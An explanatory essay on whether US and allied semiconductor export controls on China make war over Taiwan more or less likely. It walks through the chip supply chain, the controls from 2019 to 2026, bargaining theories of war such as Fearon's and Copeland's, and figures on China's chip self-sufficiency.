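# Whether semiconductor export controls raise the risk of great-power war

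## The chip supply chain, the controls and Taiwan

Since 2019 the United States has restricted Chinese companies' purchases of advanced semiconductors, or chips, and of the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which are also home to leading makers of these machines, have added their own rules. Such rules are export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods, software, services or know-how to a foreign country or firm, or allow it only under a licence. US officials defend them mainly as a way to keep militarily useful technology from China. Analysts disagree about whether the controls also change how China's leaders weigh a war. They may do so because they change which chips China can get, and most of the world's best chips come from Taiwan, an island that China claims and that the United States might fight to defend.

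### From design to finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a circuit of tiny switches called transistors. One chip in the iPhone 13 holds fifteen billion of them, as Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process by a number of nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a newer process. The number was once a physical length but is now mostly a label. Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced processes in mass production at the time. They include the processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

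Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Apple first design the circuit with specialised software. Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, all based in the US, supply nearly all of this software. Most companies that design chips own no chip factory, or fab, so they send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms in its own fabs.

Lithography is the central step inside the fab. A machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface and deposit thin films of new material, and inspection tools look for faults. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) says the process can take up to 700 steps and a dozen or more weeks of round-the-clock work. Other plants then test and package the chips. For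 AI processors, packaging includes joining the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to print the finest chip patterns. The Stimson Center put its capacity in 2022 at no more than 45 to 55 of these machines a year. ASML relies on the German firm Zeiss for its mirrors. ASML's older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Fabs can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times, at higher cost and with more waste, and a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip reached the market in a Huawei phone in 2023. American and Japanese companies dominate the market for much of the remaining equipment, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings.

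Each of these is a chokepoint, an input with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute, so losing it stops production. No country holds the whole chain, but the United States and its allies hold nearly all the chokepoints upstream of the fab, which is why the export controls can be effective.

The chokepoint in Taiwan is the fab itself. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, makes more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Schell, Diamond and Ellis in *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, the introduction to a study by the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society. The United States made 37 percent of the world's chips in 1999 and about 12 percent when they wrote. Taiwan also makes over a fifth of older "legacy" chips, and its total output supplies almost 40 percent of the computing power the world adds each year. These figures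 date from 2022 and 2023. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, so Taiwan's share has probably slipped, though the company still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first.

### The controls, 2019 to 2026

Controls on finished chips limit how much computing power Chinese companies can install in the next year or two, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese fabs can produce until Chinese firms can build equivalent machines. Chip controls also give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, but equipment controls make it harder for those suppliers to meet the demand.

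The early measures targeted single companies. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which others may sell American technology only under licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foundries abroad made for Huawei with American tools or software. It relied on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology, so an American regulation can bind a Taiwanese foundry. In 2018 a Chinese buyer had ordered and partly paid for a first EUV machine from ASML. The Stimson Center reports that US officials raised the matter with the Dutch government, and ASML never delivered the machine.

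On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its controls from individual companies to China as a whole. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, set out the new rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful processors or parts for a supercomputer. They also needed one to supply equipment to any fab in China that makes logic chips (the kind that compute) with the newer transistor designs of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or memory chips past set thresholds. If the fab was Chinese-owned, the application faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would normally refuse it. Americans also needed a licence to help any of these advanced fabs develop or produce chips.

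American rules on chipmaking machines would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese firms had filled the orders. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that limits were coming on ASML's best DUV machines, and DutchNews.nl (2023) reported an agreement on export restrictions among the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July. The Dutch licence requirement followed on 1 September, as the Government of the Netherlands announced in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). A year later the Dutch government also took over licensing for two older DUV models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). ASML had previously needed American licences for them.

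Meanwhile BIS closed gaps in the chip controls. The original rule covered a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so a designer could stay legal by slowing the connection. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing*, 2023). It also required licences for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment.

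The export controls announced on 2 December 2024 mostly targeted chip production. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, along with 140 additions to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers and fabs.

After that, US policy became less steady. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Late that month the Commerce Department told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence, but it had dropped the demand by early July as part of a trade truce. A rule of September 2025 that extended the Entity List to listed firms' affiliates lasted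 about six weeks before BIS suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

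The largest easing concerned a finished chip, Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor one generation behind the best. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for the H200 and chips of similar or lower power. A laboratory in the United States must test the shipments, American orders must not be delayed, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Applications for better chips still face a presumption of denial.

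The newest rule as of early December 2026 took effect on 19 November and tightened the controls again. It mainly targets remote access, in which a Chinese company that cannot import a chip rents time on one in a data centre elsewhere. Earlier rules left much of this trade open. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a new licence requirement for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more computing power than roughly 750 H200s. Data centres that already provide such customers with more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

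The rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Foundries must already presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a controlled AI chip, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

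The two rules of 2026 fit together awkwardly. A Chinese company may install H200s in China with a licence, but BIS still presumes it will deny licences for the same company's facilities abroad. Neither rule loosens the controls on equipment.

### What officials said the controls were for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest statement of the controls' purpose three weeks before the October 2022 rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), he said that the United States had for years used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said the sanctions on Russia had shown that controls could be more than preventive and could wear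 down an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time. BIS officials invoked his phrase about the lead in a public briefing on the new rules that October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

BIS's own announcements are more specific about military uses. The 2022 release lists weapons of mass destruction, military planning and logistics, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses. The 2023 release adds electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. The newest chips serve most of these uses through AI and supercomputing, because weapons themselves seldom need them. Bradford and colleagues observe that a new iPhone may use 3-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still relies on 90-nanometre ones.

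By December 2024 the US government had publicly stated a second aim for the controls. Besides slowing China's development of AI that could change warfare, it wanted to impair China's "indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". It was therefore trying to prevent the Chinese self-sufficiency that critics say the controls promote.

The Trump administration has given more mixed reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a commercial argument at least as much as a military one. BIS (2026) returns to the older reasoning for the November rule, presenting it as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries.

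The Stimson Center reports that Xi Jinping and other Chinese policymakers are convinced that the restrictions exist to block China's rise, and Sullivan's wording did little to reassure them. Neither Sullivan's speech nor the BIS releases of 2022, 2023 and 2024 mention Taiwan, so the claim that the controls help to prevent a war there needs evidence from other sources.

### Why the feared war is over Taiwan

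The United States and China have other disputes, but Taiwan is the one they might go to war over. The island has about 24 million people and lies 80 to 100 miles off the Chinese coast. The People's Republic has claimed it since 1949. Xi has said that reunification "must be fulfilled, and will definitely be fulfilled", but a large majority of Taiwanese prefer to keep their self-government. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has deliberately neither promised to fight for it nor ruled out doing so.

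China and the United States have both used military forces to make threats over Taiwan. In 1996 China fired missiles into the waters off Taiwan before the island's first free presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, China held live-fire exercises in six zones around the island, three of which extended into Taiwan's territorial waters.

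A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would affect the chip supply at least as directly as an invasion, the most familiar scenario. Chinese ships and aircraft could stop traffic to the island without landing troops. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its fabs need steady power as well as foreign chemicals and spare parts, so the supply of leading-edge chips could stop even if every fab were undamaged. American leaders would then have to choose between breaking the blockade, at the risk of a battle between two nuclear powers, and letting it succeed.

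### The silicon shield

The idea that the chip industry protects Taiwan goes back to Craig Addison, a Hong Kong-based former editor of an electronics magazine. In September 2000 Addison argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that the island, then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, had become too important to attack. War would cut off a large part of the world's supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. Addison thought this dependence made American intervention "highly probable", much as Kuwait's oil had in the Gulf War, and that China's leaders would have to take that into account. Addison (2001) announced a book on the thesis the following May.

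Addison's shield was broader than today's. It covered notebook computers and the firms Acer and Quanta as well as TSMC, and it worked mainly through the American response. Later writers added a second mechanism, China's own need for Taiwanese chips, and the Stimson Center's paper uses the term chiefly in that sense. If export controls cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, they weaken the second mechanism but not the first.

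Many people doubt that either works. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth, since American interest in keeping Taiwan out of Communist hands is decades older than the island's chip industry. Participants in the study that Schell and colleagues introduce did not generally accept the shield either, and expected China's leaders to base their decisions on far more than semiconductors.

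### Three arguments about the controls and war

The autarky argument is that controls push China to become self-sufficient in chips. If China relied less on foreign suppliers, it would lose less by fighting, so one restraint on war would weaken.

According to the denial argument, cutting China off from advanced chips gives it a reason to attack. Its leaders might hope to seize Taiwan's fabs, or they might strike to stop the United States from pulling ahead with chips that China cannot buy.

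Defenders of the controls reply that China still depends on foreign technology, above all on machines it cannot yet replace, and that the controls slow its military progress. A war would then do China more harm and be less likely to succeed, which should persuade its leaders to postpone it or decide against it.

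## How a trade restriction can enter a decision for war

The autarky argument, the denial argument and the defenders' reply are all about one choice: whether China's leaders would rather fight over Taiwan or go on living with the present arrangement. A simple inequality splits that choice into parts. China's leaders prefer war if

pB − C − L > Q

Here p is China's chance of winning, and B is the value its leaders put on winning. C is the military and human cost of the fighting. L is the trade and income China would lose by fighting, which economists call the opportunity cost of war. Q is the value of continued peace compared with today. It is zero if the leaders expect the future to be much like the present, and negative if they expect it to be worse.

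According to the autarky argument, controls lower L. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) makes the current case for this argument. Defenders of the controls want L to stay high. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter of the Hoover Institution study, Pottinger (2023) asked whether the United States and its partners should further restrict chipmaking tools, including less advanced ones, to prolong China's reliance on imported chips. Both camps think L restrains China, but they disagree about whether the controls raise or lower it.

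The argument that denying China advanced chips makes war more likely has two versions. In one, the hope of capturing fabs raises B, the value of winning. In the other, the prospect of watching the United States pull ahead lowers Q, the value of peace. Defenders of the controls reply that a China without advanced chips should have a lower p, the probability of winning, and Pham and Scholten grant that denial can buy time in this way.

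Both p and C also depend heavily on whether the United States would fight. In *Deterrence Gap*, a US Army War College monograph, McKinney and Harris (2024) list four trends that make a Chinese invasion more likely. One combines China's severance from the global chip supply chain with American efforts to bring chipmaking home. The severance lowers L. The American efforts matter because Chinese leaders may expect less resistance from the United States if it needs Taiwan's fabs less. McKinney and Harris judged an invasion within ten years likely and put the probability towards the upper end of a range from 51 to 80 percent, but that estimate rests on all four trends, including China's slowing growth and the military balance.

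### An example with numbers

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose p is 0.5, B is 100, C and L are 40 each, and Q is 0. War is then worth 50 − 40 − 40 = −30, which is 30 less than peace. The table changes one term at a time and then all four together.

| Change | Value of war | Value of peace | War falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | 0 | 30 |
| L falls to 30 (more self-sufficiency) | −20 | 0 | 20 |
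| B rises to 120 (fabs as a prize) | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Q falls to −10 (a worse future in peace) | −30 | −10 | 20 |
| p falls to 0.4 (slower military progress) | −40 | 0 | 40 |
| All four | −22 | −10 | 12 |

With these numbers, the controls narrow the gap between what peace and war are worth to Beijing, but China still prefers peace. The narrower gap means that a smaller shock could lead to war. Suppose a crisis, such as a Taiwanese step towards formal independence, suddenly makes peace worth 15 less to Beijing. China still keeps the peace if the gap was 30 or 20 before the crisis, but attacks if it was 12.

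The result also depends on how much Beijing's leaders value Taiwan. Because p multiplies B, leaders who value the island twice as much lose twice as much from the same drop in their chance of winning, while the same loss of trade matters no more to them. The more they value Taiwan, the more the military effect of the controls should count relative to the economic one.

Adding up the rows can count the same change twice. Suppose that controls permanently take away purchases worth 10, whether or not China fights. One can describe this as making peace worse by 10 or as reducing the trade China would lose in a war by 10, but it narrows the gap between peace and war only once. L and Q both fall only if two separate things have happened, such as Chinese factories replacing some imports and China's leaders also coming to expect that they will fall behind in AI.

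### Why costly wars happen at all

The inequality covers only China's side of the decision. China's opponents would also rather avoid a war and might offer it concessions. Since fighting destroys things that both sides value, two governments that foresee the outcome should both do better by agreeing to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such an agreement.

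In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Neither will accept less than that, but any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> respectively. A would rather fight than accept a share below p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B would rather fight than let A have more than p + c<sub>B</sub>. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, whose width is the sum of the two sides' costs. This holds if neither state seeks risk and the thing in dispute can be divided.

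Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so in the terms of the inequality, China's c is (C + L)/B. It shrinks when L falls or B rises. In the starting case above, c is 0.8, which exceeds China's 0.5 chance of winning, so China keeps the peace even though it gets nothing.

If war costs each side $10 instead of $20 in the $100 example, each will insist on at least $40, and the range of acceptable splits narrows from $40 wide to $20 wide. The first effect is on the terms of the bargain, because a China with less to lose can hold out for more, and its opponents can still prefer conceding more to fighting. The autarky argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why the two sides would miss a deal that both prefer to war.

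Private information can lead to war. Each government knows better than its opponent how willing it is to fight, and each has a reason to exaggerate its willingness. In an appendix, Fearon analyses a game in which state A makes one demand and state B either accepts it or fights. A does not know B's costs of fighting. Fearon proves that there is always some risk of war if A's own costs are low enough.

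In an invented example, the stakes are $100, each side is equally likely to win, and B's cost of war is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $40. If war would cost A $40, its best demand is $50, and B accepts. If war would cost A $20, its best demand rises to $60, and the risk of war is 25 percent. At a cost of $10, A demands $65, and the risk is 37.5 percent. This supplies the step missing from the autarky argument. If A is China and B is the United States, whose readiness to fight is deliberately unclear, a fall in L makes a bold demand more attractive to China, which may then misjudge the American response.

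War may also occur because the disputed issue cannot be divided. Fearon is sceptical of this explanation, because states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another, and he suspects that domestic politics is the usual reason when they do not. Taiwan may be indivisible in practice, if no leader in Beijing can settle for anything short of unification and no government in Taipei can accept it. There would then be no compromise for lower costs to undermine. China's decision would follow the original inequality, in which L restrains it directly.

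### When neither side can promise restraint

Two governments may agree about their relative strength and still fight if that strength is about to shift. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, rather than an attack, as the usual account holds. The rival would promise to make no new demands, since it does not want to be attacked while it is weak. But no authority can enforce that promise, and the rival will have good reason to break it once it is strong.

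Fearon's formal model covers many periods, and whether war occurs in it depends on how far power shifts. Suppose the disputed issue is worth 1 a year, each state values each year at 0.9 of the year before, and a war would cost the declining state 2. Its rival would win a war today with probability 0.3. The winner would control the issue permanently, which is worth 10, so a war now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the declining state.

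If the rival's chance will rise to 0.6 next year, the rival will then be able to demand 80 percent of the issue every year. Even if it concedes everything this year, peace is worth only 2.8 to the declining state, which attacks. If the rival's chance will rise only to 0.35, peace is worth 5.05, and a sufficiently generous offer this year prevents the war. With δ for the weight on next year, p₁ and p₂ for the rival's chances now and later, and c for the declining state's cost of war, Fearon's condition for an attack is

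δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Either country could have a motive for preventive war if it expects its relative power to decline. If the controls work, the gap in computing power widens, and Chinese leaders may expect to bargain over Taiwan from a weaker position in ten years than today. The United States cannot credibly promise not to use its lead. But many Americans think their own country is the one in relative decline. Controls that slow China's rise would reduce that decline and so weaken any American motive for preventive war.

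Fearon argues that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, in this way. Selling a rival chips that are good but not the best, such as the H200, could in principle reduce its incentive to attack in the same way.

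Growing dependence can shift power between rivals. A state that relies more on its rival's goods each year has more to lose by fighting, and the rival can use that to extract better terms. If the dependent state's leaders foresee this, they may prefer to fight before it happens. Defenders of export controls hope to prolong China's reliance on imports, which would make a future war more damaging to China but would also give Washington leverage that Beijing may not want to accept.

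History gives the preventive logic some support, but that logic seldom explains a war by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army was growing fast and that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a general war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. If so, a model of this kind can show whether a policy makes war more or less likely, but it cannot predict when a war will happen.

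### The liberal theory and its rival

The idea that L keeps the peace is much older than these models. In the 1850s Richard Cobden, the British campaigner for free trade, held that commerce gave each nation a stake in the others' prosperity. Shortly before the First World War, Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest no longer paid, because it destroyed the commercial ties that the conqueror's wealth depended on. In the 1980s the political scientist Richard Rosecrance updated the thesis by contrasting states that seek land with states that grow rich through trade. Political scientists call this the liberal view, which holds that a state that depends more on trade has more reason to avoid war.

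The modern version quantifies L. Thoenig (2024) combines a standard model of trade flows with a negotiation game in which talks can fail and end in war. The framework can simulate how a trade policy affects a country's welfare when the policy also changes the risk of conflict. How much a country loses from a war depends on where it buys its imports, so total trade is a poor guide to L. A country that can easily replace an enemy's goods with another supplier's loses little by fighting that enemy.

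In the opposing realist view, dependence is a weakness. A state that needs foreign oil or metals can be cut off in a crisis, and it may go to war to secure its supplies. The most important goods can be cheap, since an economy may spend little on an input and still stop without it.

Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, pointed out that neither the liberal nor the realist view fits the two world wars. Liberals have trouble explaining why the European powers went to war in 1914, when trade among them was at a record level, and realists have trouble explaining why they hadn't done so earlier, since trade had been high for thirty years. Germany and Japan, the most aggressive great powers of the 1930s, depended heavily on imports, as realists would expect, but they had depended on them even more in the 1920s, when they kept the peace.

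Copeland's solution was to add leaders' expectations of future trade. Dependence gives a state a reason to keep the peace if it is confident that trade will continue, because it will keep benefiting. If it expects to lose access, dependence gives it a reason to consider war, because it expects to decline under peace, and more steeply the more dependent it is. In Copeland's terms, the expected value of trade turns negative, and the value of continued peace with it, so Q in the inequality falls below zero. This can happen while current trade is high, as Copeland thinks it did for Germany in 1914. Expectations of trade can also improve relations when current trade is low. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded in the early 1970s or the late 1980s, but American hints of more trade helped to improve relations in both periods.

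A liberal can answer that L always meant the future trade a state gives up by fighting. A state that expects to lose that trade anyway gives up less by fighting, so on this reading Copeland has described one way for L to shrink. Evidence is also a problem, because Copeland judges expectations mainly from what leaders wrote and said in private, which historians can read decades later. Nobody outside Beijing has such records for Xi Jinping's government, so claims about China's present expectations rest on its public statements and behaviour.

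### Whether self-sufficiency calms or endangers

In the liberal view, a China that had actually become self-sufficient would be more dangerous, because it could fight without losing much. Copeland's theory implies that it would be less dangerous, because a state that no longer needs foreign supplies has no reason to fear losing them, and so no reason to fight for them.

A small extension of the inequality shows when each is right. Let K be what China would lose if foreign suppliers cut it off, q the chance that peace keeps the supplies coming, and s the chance that China would hold them at the end of a war. China then expects to lose (1 − q)K in peace and (1 − s)K in war. Dependence therefore favours peace by (q − s)K.

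If China is sure of its supplies in peace and would certainly lose them in war, q is 1 and s is 0. Dependence then restrains China by the full amount of K, which was 40 in the starting case. If its leaders instead see only a 10 percent chance of keeping access in peace and a 30 percent chance of securing the supplies by force, the weight of dependence is (0.1 − 0.3) × 40 = −8, which favours war. Self-sufficiency reduces K, which weakens the restraint if q is larger than s, or the motive for war if s is larger than q.

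The argument therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders think force is more likely than patience to get them chips. Pham and Scholten give a reason to think the chance of getting chips by force is low. A conqueror can pump captured oil, as Japan planned to do in Southeast Asia, but captured fabs would still need their foreign suppliers. They concede that if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentive would favour an invasion.

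Even if s is zero, so that war could never secure the chips, pessimism about access is still dangerous. Dependence then gives China no motive for war, but it restrains China only to the extent that China still expects to be supplied. If q also falls to zero, K no longer affects the decision. In the starting case, war then offers an even chance of winning 100 at a military cost of 40, which makes it better than peace by 10. Both theories therefore imply that it is risky to make a dependent China despair of access, but they differ on what happens once China no longer needs the goods.

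### What Copeland has said about chips

Copeland (2022) applied his theory to Taiwan in *When Trade Leads to War*, six weeks before the October 2022 controls. He compared China's need for Taiwanese chips to Japan's need for oil before 1941, and thought China could not catch up with the United States without the chips. In his view, if Chinese officials came to suspect that Washington would cut off the supply, they might decide to take the island at once to avoid long-term decline. In the terms used above, he was warning of a fall in q.

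He wanted the Biden administration to keep the advanced Dutch machines needed to make chips out of China, but to assure Beijing that it would go on receiving chips from Taiwan. He expected China's leaders to dislike this dependence but accept it, because an attack on Taiwan would bring sanctions and might wreck the fabs. The October rules followed only part of this advice, since they restricted the most powerful AI processors as well as machines.

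Copeland's next book, *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), added that trade expectations can worsen in a spiral. A state's expectations depend partly on what it thinks its rival is like, and a harder policy on one side can persuade the other that it faces an enemy. Nathaniel Smith, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, concluded from it that Washington should not worsen the expectations of an adversary already in economic decline.

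Copeland nevertheless supports continued technology restrictions. In *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots, he said that they had probably sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency somewhat, but that Xi had already set that goal when he came to power. He thought it "quite obvious" that they had slowed China down, though he granted that China could find ways round them.

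This is in tension with the 2022 article, which compared China's dependence on chips to Japan's earlier dependence on oil, but it fits his view of the wider relationship. He told Odd Lots that an attack on Taiwan was very unlikely because China depends on world trade for growth and domestic stability, and he cited an estimate that sanctions after an invasion would shrink its economy by about 17 percent. He feared a general decoupling of the two economies, which could persuade Chinese leaders that they would lose the markets and materials they need whatever they did. By that reasoning, the tariffs of April 2025, which briefly reached 145 percent on Chinese goods, raised the risk of war more than the chip controls had.

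## Have controls made China more self-sufficient?

The autarky argument starts from the claims that China has become less dependent on foreign chips and chipmaking tools, and that the controls are part of the reason. Copeland only partly accepts the second claim because he thinks Xi Jinping wanted self-sufficiency from the start. China's plans from before the controls support his view, but they don't show how much difference the controls made.

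### Plans made before the controls

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the chip industry in June 2014. The guidelines called for mass production of 16- or 14-nanometre chips by 2020, and for the main branches of the industry to reach an advanced international level by 2030. That September the government and several state-owned companies set up an investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time). A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Local governments added their own money, cheap land and tax breaks.

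The best-known target comes from Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015. It aimed for Chinese producers to supply 40 percent of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Analysts usually treat the second figure as a goal for China to make 70 percent of the chips it uses.

These plans came years before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, but after some earlier American restrictions. *The End of Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the United States tried to limit sales of powerful processors to China in the early 2000s. The Commerce Department talked even then of keeping China "two generations behind", and one effect was that the Chinese tried harder to build a chip industry. So the plans of 2014 and 2015 show what China wanted before the present controls, but not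 what it would have wanted without any restrictions.

China received a sharper warning in April 2018, when the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, because it had broken a settlement over sanctions violations. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and survived because President Trump had the ban lifted that summer. The Big Fund's second round came in 2019, after both the ZTE ban and the Huawei listing.

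Chinese chipmakers had also made technical progress before October 2022. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, concluded in July 2022 that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, had been making 7-nanometre chips since 2021 (Hogan 2023, *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress*). SMIC had moved from 14 to 7 nanometres in only two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung. The October 2022 rules were meant to hold China at 14 nanometres, a goal Hogan calls unrealistic because SMIC had already passed that point. But SMIC used imported deep ultraviolet machines, so its success is weak evidence of what China could do with its own tools.

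The goal has since become broader. In September 2026 the Chinese government published its plan for electronics manufacturing in 2026 to 2030. *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the plan's first priority for strengthening the industry's foundations is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits". Analysts quoted in the article see a shift from piecemeal fixes to rebuilding the whole sector. A government would plan this way if it expected to lose suppliers at any stage, although the 2014 guidelines also covered everything from design to equipment and materials.

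### Why the self-sufficiency figures disagree

Estimates of China's self-sufficiency in chips differ by a factor of several, mostly because they measure different things.

China looks more self-sufficient in chips when measured by volume than by value, because its output is much stronger in cheap chips than in expensive ones. For example, a country might use 990 simple chips that cost $1 each and ten AI processors that cost $1,000 each in a year. If it makes all of the simple chips and none of the processors, it is 99 percent self-sufficient by volume and 9 percent by value. Factories in China made 484.28 billion chips in 2025, up from 108.72 billion in 2015, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026), an article in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. In these totals, a power-control chip for a washing machine counts the same as an AI processor.

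China's self-sufficiency also depends on who owns the fabs there, since Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all run large ones. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that fabs in China supplied about 16 percent of the Chinese chip market by value in 2020, but that companies headquartered in China supplied only about 6 percent. Neither figure quite fits a war, because the foreign-owned fabs would remain in China but lose the engineers, spare parts and process knowledge that their parent companies provide.

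China's measured self-sufficiency also depends on which chips count as Chinese demand. Electronics factories in China buy many chips that leave the country again inside phones and computers. Including these chips gives a lower rate of self-sufficiency than counting only the chips that Chinese people and companies end up using. The rate also depends on whether chips are classified by who designs them or who makes them. A phone processor that Huawei designs and TSMC makes counts as Chinese only if chips are classified by designer.

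The investor website 中财网, in *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (2026), puts sales by China's chip industry in 2025 at 1,733.1 billion yuan, or 27.4 percent of the world market. This widely quoted share does not measure self-sufficiency, because it compares Chinese sales with world demand, while the 70 percent target was about China's own demand. Chinese industry totals of this kind also commonly combine the revenues of designers, fabs and packaging plants, which counts the same chip more than once.

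In 2021 IC Insights forecast that production in China would meet about 19 percent of Chinese demand by value in 2025. China has probably done better than that, but it has fallen far short of its 70 percent target on any measure by value.

### Where China stands in late 2026

Chinese foundries do best with mature chips, made with older processes, usually 28 nanometres or more. In the first half of 2026 they ran at full capacity, raised their prices and made money, mainly by selling to Chinese customers. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that China still lags in lithography, in the best tools for measuring wafers, and in making the most advanced chips.

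The change has been faster in equipment. Chinese-made machines were about 35 percent of those installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang 2026). A ten-point rise in one year suggests that the figure covers newly installed machines rather than everything the fabs own. Government pressure may explain part of the rise. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

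The share of Chinese machines in a fab matters less to the risk of war than which machines are still foreign. A wafer has to pass through every step, so a fab with Chinese etching and cleaning tools but Dutch lithography tools would stop soon after the lithography tools broke down, even if 80 percent of its equipment were Chinese. A rising share therefore reduces China's losses from a cut-off only a little until China can replace the last foreign machines its fabs can't run without.

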